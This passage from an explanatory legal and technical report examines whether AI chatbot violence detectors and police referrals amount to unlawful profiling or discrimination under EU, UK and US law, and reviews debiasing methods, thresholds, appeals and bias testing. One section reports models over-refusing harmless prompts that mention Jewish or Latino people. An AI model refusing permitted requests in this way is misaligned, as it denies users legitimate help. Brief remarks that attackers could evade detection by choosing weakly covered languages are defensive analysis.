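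Private companies can break the ban too. The guidelines mention companies that have public powers by law, that predict crime at the request of the police, or that have a legal duty to assess the risk of specific crimes, as banks do for money laundering. The guidelines exclude companies that profile customers in their ordinary business to protect their own interests, if any prediction of crime is accidental and secondary.

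A violence detector in a chatbot fits neither description well. OpenAI has no public powers, and the Digital Services Act would at most require it to report threats, not to predict them. But when a company's staff judge whether a user is likely to attack someone, the prediction is hardly accidental, and it is meant to protect other people as well as the company's own business. The guidelines do not settle this case, and they are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that authoritative interpretation is up to the Court of Justice.

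A system that escapes the ban can still be unlawful. If the police or someone acting for them use AI to assess the risk of offending, the Act generally classes it as high-risk and provides for safeguards such as competent human oversight. Other laws also apply. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to help assess the risk of reoffending. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found that OxRec misjudged a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law, and that the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it.

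### Who answers for a referral

Several of these rules apply to only one end of the chain:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN treaty against racial discrimination | States, including their police | Racial profiling, as the committee interprets the treaty |
| European Convention on Human Rights | States, including their police | Discriminatory police checks |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The company | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions |
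| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | The police, through national law | Similar decisions, and profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(d) | The police and some companies | Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
| US Constitution | Government, including the police | Intentional discrimination |

The Law Enforcement Directive is the EU's data protection law for the police. Its Article 11(3) bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion, and the European Commission interprets this as including indirect discrimination. Of the rules on profiling, this one most directly combines the term's two meanings. But it applies only when the police or a body with public powers processes the data, so it normally doesn't cover a detector that a company runs for its own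 purposes.

States have some responsibility for racial discrimination by companies. The UN treaty requires them to end such discrimination by "any persons, group or organization". The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination asks states to make companies that develop or use algorithms respect equality and disclose whether the police have access to people's private data. It also asks states to investigate and punish all algorithmic bias. A state that knew a company's referrals were biased and did nothing could therefore be violating the treaty. But the United States ratified the treaty with a reservation that limits its obligations concerning private conduct.

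Companies have responsibilities of their own under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They should look for harm they might cause, act to prevent it, track whether that works and report on it. For an AI company, this would mean measuring false referrals by group and helping people it had wrongly reported. The committee adds that a company should not sell or deploy a profiling system if the risk of discrimination is too high or can't be reduced. But nobody can sue under the Guiding Principles, and a company that ignores them may face only criticism.

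National equality laws are more useful to a reported user. In Great Britain, a service provider may not discriminate by subjecting a customer to "any other detriment", and a false report to the police seems an obvious one. The test for indirect discrimination would be the same as for a ban, but the company would have to justify a greater harm, because an arrest is far worse than a closed account.

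In the United States, the Constitution restricts the government, not private companies. A company's conduct counts as state action only in limited circumstances, mainly when the company performs a function that traditionally belongs exclusively to government, when the government compels the conduct, or when the company acts jointly with officials. Calling the police is not normally enough. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it, and courts have generally held that services that search voluntarily are not government agents. If a law compelled AI companies to scan for threats, courts could treat those companies as government agents.

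The police are state actors, but a user who sues them under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection must prove a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that unequal results alone do not violate that guarantee. The case concerned a written test for police recruits in Washington, DC, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. Three years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Court explained that officials must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Police who kept using a company's referrals after learning that the referrals were biased would probably be acting only "in spite of" the harm.

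### A referral based on a stated plan

Suppose a user writes that he has bought a rifle and will shoot a named colleague on Friday. A detector flags the message, a reviewer reads the whole conversation, and the company calls the police. This is not racial profiling, because the suspicion is based on what the user wrote. The detector's score is still profiling under the GDPR, but a person decided to make the report, and the regulation's recital 50 supports reporting an individual threat. The AI Act's ban should not apply, because the prediction is based on more than the user's characteristics.

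The referral is therefore almost certainly lawful, even if he turns out to have been joking. A false positive is not in itself illegal profiling. If the company reported this message from an Arab user but dismissed the same message from others, that would be unlawful direct discrimination, although an outsider could prove it only by comparing many cases.

How clear a plan must be to count as an objective and verifiable fact remains untested. A plan that includes a rifle, a name and a date seems clear enough, but OpenAI's flexible criteria allow referrals without any of these details.

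### A dialect-sensitive score that a reviewer confirms

Suppose the AAE speaker writes an angry but harmless message about her boss. The detector scores it above the threshold, but would have scored the same message in standard English below the threshold. A reviewer who doesn't know the dialect also mistakes the message for a threat, and the company reports her to the police.

Reviewers see only the messages that the detector selects, so even equally careful review of every flag leaves the detector's disparity in place. This weakens the argument the company would make, that the reviewer's independent judgement makes the detector's bias irrelevant.

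Even so, most of the rules on profiling do not clearly cover her case. The police did not knowingly rely on her race. Article 22 does not apply if the review was genuine. The AI Act's ban probably doesn't apply either, because the detector evaluated a message she actually wrote. She could reply that a harmless message is not a fact linked to a crime. If her dialect raised the score, she could also argue that the prediction was really based on a personal characteristic, but no court has decided whether that argument works.

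In Europe, her best claim against the company is therefore indirect discrimination, not unlawful profiling, and she would need error rates by group to support it. Against the police, she could cite *Wa Baile* to argue that known bias and weak safeguards shift the burden of proof. In Great Britain, she could also cite *Bridges* to argue that the police should have asked about bias. Both arguments are untested for tips from a private company. They would be stronger if the police had a regular arrangement with the company than if they had responded to one urgent call.

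In the United States, her constitutional claim would probably fail, since the company is not a state actor and nobody acted because of her race.

### Nationality or religion as a signal

Finally, suppose a company decides that messages about weapons are more worrying if the user is Muslim or comes from a particular country, and raises those users' risk scores. The company is deliberately using a group characteristic in the decision, so human review afterwards does not fix the problem.

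Using religion to predict violence would almost certainly be unlawful in the EU. Religion is sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, and a company has no obvious exception for using it this way. EU equality law does not cover religious discrimination in services, so data protection law fills that gap. In Great Britain, using religion this way would also be direct discrimination. If police or border officials used it to screen passengers, they would violate the ban in *Ligue des droits humains*.

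Nationality is less well protected in EU law. It is neither sensitive data under the GDPR nor a protected ground in the Race Equality Directive. The AI Act lists it as a characteristic but bans only predictions based solely on such characteristics, so a company could try to defend a score that combined nationality with a real threat. A user could answer that nationality stood in for ethnic origin, or that the scoring was unfair under the GDPR's general principles. British law is clearer. It treats nationality as part of race, so counting it in the score is direct discrimination.

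Police who adopted the signal would be in a worse legal position. Relying on national origin "to any degree" counts as racial profiling, and the European Court of Human Rights requires very weighty reasons for treating people differently solely because of nationality. *Wa Baile v. Switzerland*, a case summary by the legal advocacy group Open Society Justice Initiative, states that general biased assumptions and social prejudice are not a sufficient justification.

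Specific information about a person may be an exception. If a witness has told the police that a particular suspect is Belgian, his nationality helps to identify him without casting suspicion on all Belgians. Likewise, a user who writes that he has joined an armed group is describing his conduct, not just his beliefs. The phrase "to any degree" could be read to forbid even using the witness's description, but the definition that allows an objective and reasonable justification would permit it.

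In the United States, if a police force openly used religion or national origin as a signal, the user would not have to infer the force's purpose from statistics, and courts would demand a very strong justification. A private company that used the same signal in its detector would not violate the Constitution unless it was acting for or with the government, for example because the police had asked it to look for users of a certain nationality. California's Unruh Act, which covers religion and citizenship, would be a better basis for a claim because the company used the signal intentionally. It is an open question whether the act applies to a report to the police and whether Section 230 would block the claim.

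## Ways to reduce the disparity, and their legal limits

A company that raises a user's risk score because of her religion or nationality takes a serious legal risk. The same laws can limit how it repairs a biased detector, because some repairs also treat people differently by group.

Before choosing a fix, the company has to know whether its detector flags too much or too little. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of harmless image requests in standard English, and that dialect made no significant difference to this rate. But the tool caught 30% of harmful requests in standard English and 27% of the same requests in African American English (AAE). Making it more lenient towards AAE would let through more harmful requests and prevent almost no false flags.

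### Labels and training data

In the 2019 experiment, labellers who knew that a tweet was probably in AAE were less likely to call it offensive. Another remedy, recruiting more labellers from minority groups, could increase the number of flags. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), members of racial minorities were generally more likely than others to want the same online comments removed. The estimated probability was 39% for Asian participants, 35% for Black participants and 33% for Hispanic participants. A detector trained on their labels might protect these groups better from abuse but also flag more harmless messages.

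Relabelling is expensive, so researchers first tried to train fairer classifiers on the biased labels. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to hide dialect from the classifier. Their system has three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an "adversary" uses them to guess whether it is in AAE. Training adjusts the encoder and classifier to minimise

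α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the dialect guess from 50%)

If the adversary can do no better than a coin toss, the numbers contain little information about dialect that the classifier could penalise. The researchers set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding dialect. They got these results with the Founta dataset:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless AAE tweets in the dataset labelled abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% |
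| Tweets in a separate AAE sample labelled abusive | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 81.2% | 80.3% |

About 85% of the false positives remained. With the Davidson dataset, the false positive rate for AAE rose from 38% to 43%, but the test data contained only 49 harmless AAE tweets, so the difference is about two tweets. When the researchers trained the system longer to remove more dialect information, its accuracy in detecting abuse dropped sharply.

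In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several automatic debiasing methods with correcting the labels. To find suspect labels, they had GPT-3 rewrite African American English tweets labelled toxic in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the new version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

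| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Flag rate for Black authors divided by rate for white authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 1.74 |
| Training that discourages reliance on dialect | 16.1% | 1.67 |
| Training on only the hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 1.53 |

Relabelling did best on both measures, though three-quarters of the false positives remained. Training on the hardest examples reduced false positives on text in African American English (AAE) but slightly widened the relative gap between Black and white authors, so a remedy for dialect bias may not reduce racial bias.

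The researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them. If that rate is typical, about 150 of the changes were doubtful, and some may have trained the classifier to miss abuse. The researchers warned against using the method in practice and recommended employing AAE speakers or experts instead.

Halevy and colleagues added a second classifier, specialised in AAE, to recheck flagged tweets that appeared to be in the dialect. In the Founta dataset, this reduced the false positive rate for AAE from 22.9% to 18.3% and raised the share of toxic AAE tweets the system missed from 0.1% to 1.6%. The test included only 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet. In another test, the system let through two tweets abusing Black people because the dialect model mistook them for AAE and the specialised classifier then cleared them.

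More varied training data seems more promising. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English, its false positive rates for five other varieties differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the gap, and including even 1% non-standard text reduced it to about 0.1 points.

That result is probably too good to expect elsewhere. The harmless requests came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so the filter could largely tell them apart by subject. A language model also wrote the dialect text for both training and testing. Still, adding harmless dialect text to the training data takes little work, and Haq and Saldías suspect that dialect disparities come from particular training methods rather than from language models as such.

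### Written policies and reasoning models

Many recent guard models can apply a written policy that the operator supplies, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the model. If such a model kept flagging a harmless idiom, the operator could add an exception the same day. *GSPR* (2025) describes a model that reasons step by step about a list of safety rules. The model in *LPG* (2026) analyses the writer's intent, selects the relevant rules and names any that the text breaks. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a model that can also write out its reasoning for later audits.

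*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The models flagged roughly half as many posts when given detailed rules and exceptions instead of only a short description of each category. Their F1 score, which combines precision and detection, also improved by up to 25%.

The researchers judged 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts to be harmful. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 of the 973 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 1.5%. GPT-5.6 caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts in this sample but caught only 12% of the harmful ones.

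These figures are for posts in general, and halving every group's false positives would leave the ratio between two groups unchanged. A model may also fail to apply a rule it is given, as happened when Chance and Chang tested definitions of reclaimed slurs. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each cited only about half of the 177 rules. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), a test of how models rate potential marriage partners, telling Llama-4 to ignore caste reduced the gap between same-caste and cross-caste ratings by only about a third.

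Specialised guard models can be harder to correct this way. Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

### Separate thresholds

Ghimire found more false positives in AAE at almost every threshold, so moving a single threshold for everyone would not have closed the gap. Separate thresholds can. In the earlier example with two bell curves, harmless messages from group B scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than those from group A. If the company keeps A's threshold at 3 and raises B's to 3.3, then

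false positive rate for B = P(Z > 3.3 − 0.3) = P(Z > 3) = 0.13%

where Z follows a standard bell curve. This is exactly A's rate, and the same adjustment works at any starting threshold.

The cost depends on how B's harmful messages score. Suppose A's harmful messages average 4, with the same spread, so the detector catches 84% of them:

| Average score of B's harmful messages | Caught at threshold 3 | Caught at threshold 3.3 |
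| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4.0 | 84% | 76% |

If B's dialect adds 0.3 to every score, the higher threshold for B gives both groups the same error rates. If the dialect raises only the scores of harmless messages, the company will miss a larger share of threats from B than from A, and no pair of thresholds can equalise both error rates across the groups.

In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe a different test, which they used at Facebook. They measured what share of the posts scoring close to the threshold really broke the rules. With the formula used earlier for police referrals, that share can be used to work out how heavily the company is weighing missed threats against false flags. Suppose 30% of English messages near the threshold are real threats, but only 10% of Arabic ones. The company is then acting as if a missed threat were 2.3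 times as bad as a false flag in English and nine times as bad in Arabic. If it raised the Arabic threshold until the share reached 30%, it would be requiring equally strong evidence to flag a message in either language.

Bakalar and colleagues, like Long, would normally accept unequal false positive rates if base rates differ. They would make an exception if errors harm one group more, which could matter for referrals to the police if officers tend to treat that group more harshly.

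### When a separate threshold is itself discrimination

Suppose the company chooses thresholds by ethnicity, and a harmless message from a member of A scores 3.1. The company closes her account, but would not have done so if she had belonged to B. In the EU and Great Britain, that looks like direct discrimination, and as in the swimming pool case, good intentions would not excuse it. Lord Phillips applied the same principle to race in a 2009 case about admissions to JFS, a Jewish school in London, in a passage that Kelly-Lyth quotes.

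The company could argue that the higher threshold is positive action. The EU's Race Equality Directive lets countries permit measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, but the Court of Justice has interpreted similar exceptions for women narrowly. A better argument is that the higher threshold does not favour B. If B's dialect inflates its members' scores, a score of 3.1 is weaker evidence against them than against members of A. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) examines whether fairness adjustments count as positive action or are a way to meet the ordinary duty not to discriminate.

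That argument is persuasive if the company can show that its detector's scores are less reliable for B. It is much weaker if the scores are equally reliable across groups and the company only wants equal false positive rates, because the company would then be treating equally strong evidence differently depending on ethnicity.

In the United States, Section 1981 also protects white people from intentional discrimination. A threshold based on African American English (AAE) instead of race might still count as intentional discrimination. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), disparate treatment can include choosing data that correlates with group membership in order to treat groups differently.

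Setting a separate threshold for each language is easier to defend in Europe. Software can identify Arabic without guessing anyone's ethnicity, and the same threshold would apply to a Danish student practising her Arabic. EU law protects language only through ethnic origin, so a user would probably have to claim indirect discrimination. The company could try to justify the thresholds with evidence that the same score means different things in different languages. California is riskier because the Unruh Act protects "primary language". In practice, someone planning an attack could also switch to the language with the highest threshold.

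Improving the training data avoids most of these legal problems, because the company uses information about dialects when it builds the detector, then applies the same detector and threshold to everyone.

### Reviewers, reasons and appeals

A reviewer who knows a group's dialect can correct mistakes the detector still makes. In the two-group example, the detector flags 209 members of group B, of whom nine are real threats. At 15 minutes each, reviewing these cases takes about 52 hours, which a large AI company can easily afford. As calculated earlier, dismissing 99% of the false flags instead of 95% would cut wrongful referrals in B from ten to two. Dismissing a real threat would be a more serious loss than the reviewers' time, but knowing the dialect should help them recognise threats too.

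Such reviewers are harder to find for languages with few speakers, and there is no time to wait for one when a threat is urgent. Their decisions could also improve the detector, since every flag they correctly dismiss is an example of harmless text that it misclassified. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on social media moderation, notes that automated tools lack examples of local dialects and calls for more research on this kind of feedback.

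A user who loses her account needs to know which message caused the ban and which rule the company thinks she broke. A reason such as "threat of violence" would not reveal that her dialect raised the score, but seeing the message would let her explain what she meant. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to explain such bans, including what facts they relied on and whether they used automation. Online platforms must also offer an appeal that isn't decided by software alone, and users can take the dispute to a certified outside body. These appeal rights probably don't cover private chats with an assistant, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public.

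AI companies could offer the same rights voluntarily. The *SoK* survey also recommends appeals to an independent authority, which would help if a company's appeal staff misread the dialect the same way its reviewers did. Companies should check a random sample of bans as well, because many wrongly banned users never appeal. For refusals, a formal appeal would usually take longer than rephrasing the question. The assistant could instead ask what the user means before refusing, although a dangerous user could lie.

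Explanations can help attackers avoid detection, and telling someone about a police referral straight away could warn a real attacker. A company could reasonably delay that notice until the danger has passed, but should not withhold it forever.

If the company discovers that a referral was a mistake, it should tell the police, restore the account and delete the violation from the user's record. It should also remove the message from any training data that labels it a threat. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to inform everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A user might struggle to invoke this rule, because the record of what she wrote is accurate and only the company's interpretation was wrong.

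### Publishing error rates

Error rates by group can reveal problems that an overall rate hides. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

AI companies could publish false positive rates and reviewers' dismissal rates by language, which would be more useful than the accuracy figures platforms report under the Digital Services Act. Publishing the share of threats the detector misses in each language is riskier, because attackers could choose the language with the weakest detection. Companies could give those figures to a regulator or an independent auditor instead.

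### Testing for bias without knowing who the users are

To calculate error rates by race or religion, a company needs to know the race or religion of at least some users. Most AI companies don't ask, and guessing from what people write is intrusive and unreliable. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a company also needs a specific legal exception to use such data.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally allowed the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only by providers of high-risk AI systems. In its *Algorithms artificial intelligence and discrimination report* (2025), Norway's equality ombud (LDO) expected the article to become an important tool against discrimination. A detector that a chatbot company runs for its own purposes is probably not high-risk, so the article would not have applied to it.

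That changed with the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It deleted Article 10(5) and added Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and models and the organisations that use them. The company must show that using sensitive data is strictly necessary to find or correct a bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also meet six conditions:

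- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
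- The company's records explain why it needed the data.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises the new law for weakening or complicating safeguards on sensitive data. The law can also reasonably be criticised for not going far enough, because Article 4a permits companies to test these systems for bias but does not require them to. The ban on access by other parties also seems to prevent companies from giving the data to independent researchers, who would be more credible than the companies.

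Under the condition about other data, a company should try substitutes first. Matched test sets require no information about users. The company could pay speakers of a dialect to write both versions of each message, which would avoid the artificial text in Kim and colleagues' study. It could still argue that it needs sensitive data to measure error rates among real users. Fewer legal restrictions apply to measuring error rates by language, because language is not itself sensitive data under the GDPR.

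Volunteer panels can provide evidence about real users under a separate GDPR exception for explicit consent. Zhou and colleagues tested their classifiers on tweets from a survey in which 374 African American and 3,184 white participants reported their race. A similar panel could donate chats with an AI assistant. The 23,500 harmless messages per group in the earlier sample-size example could come from 235 people donating 100 messages each, but in practice the panel would need more people because messages by the same person tend to trigger the same mistakes. Volunteers may also leave out their most private or angry messages, which are probably the most likely to be falsely flagged.
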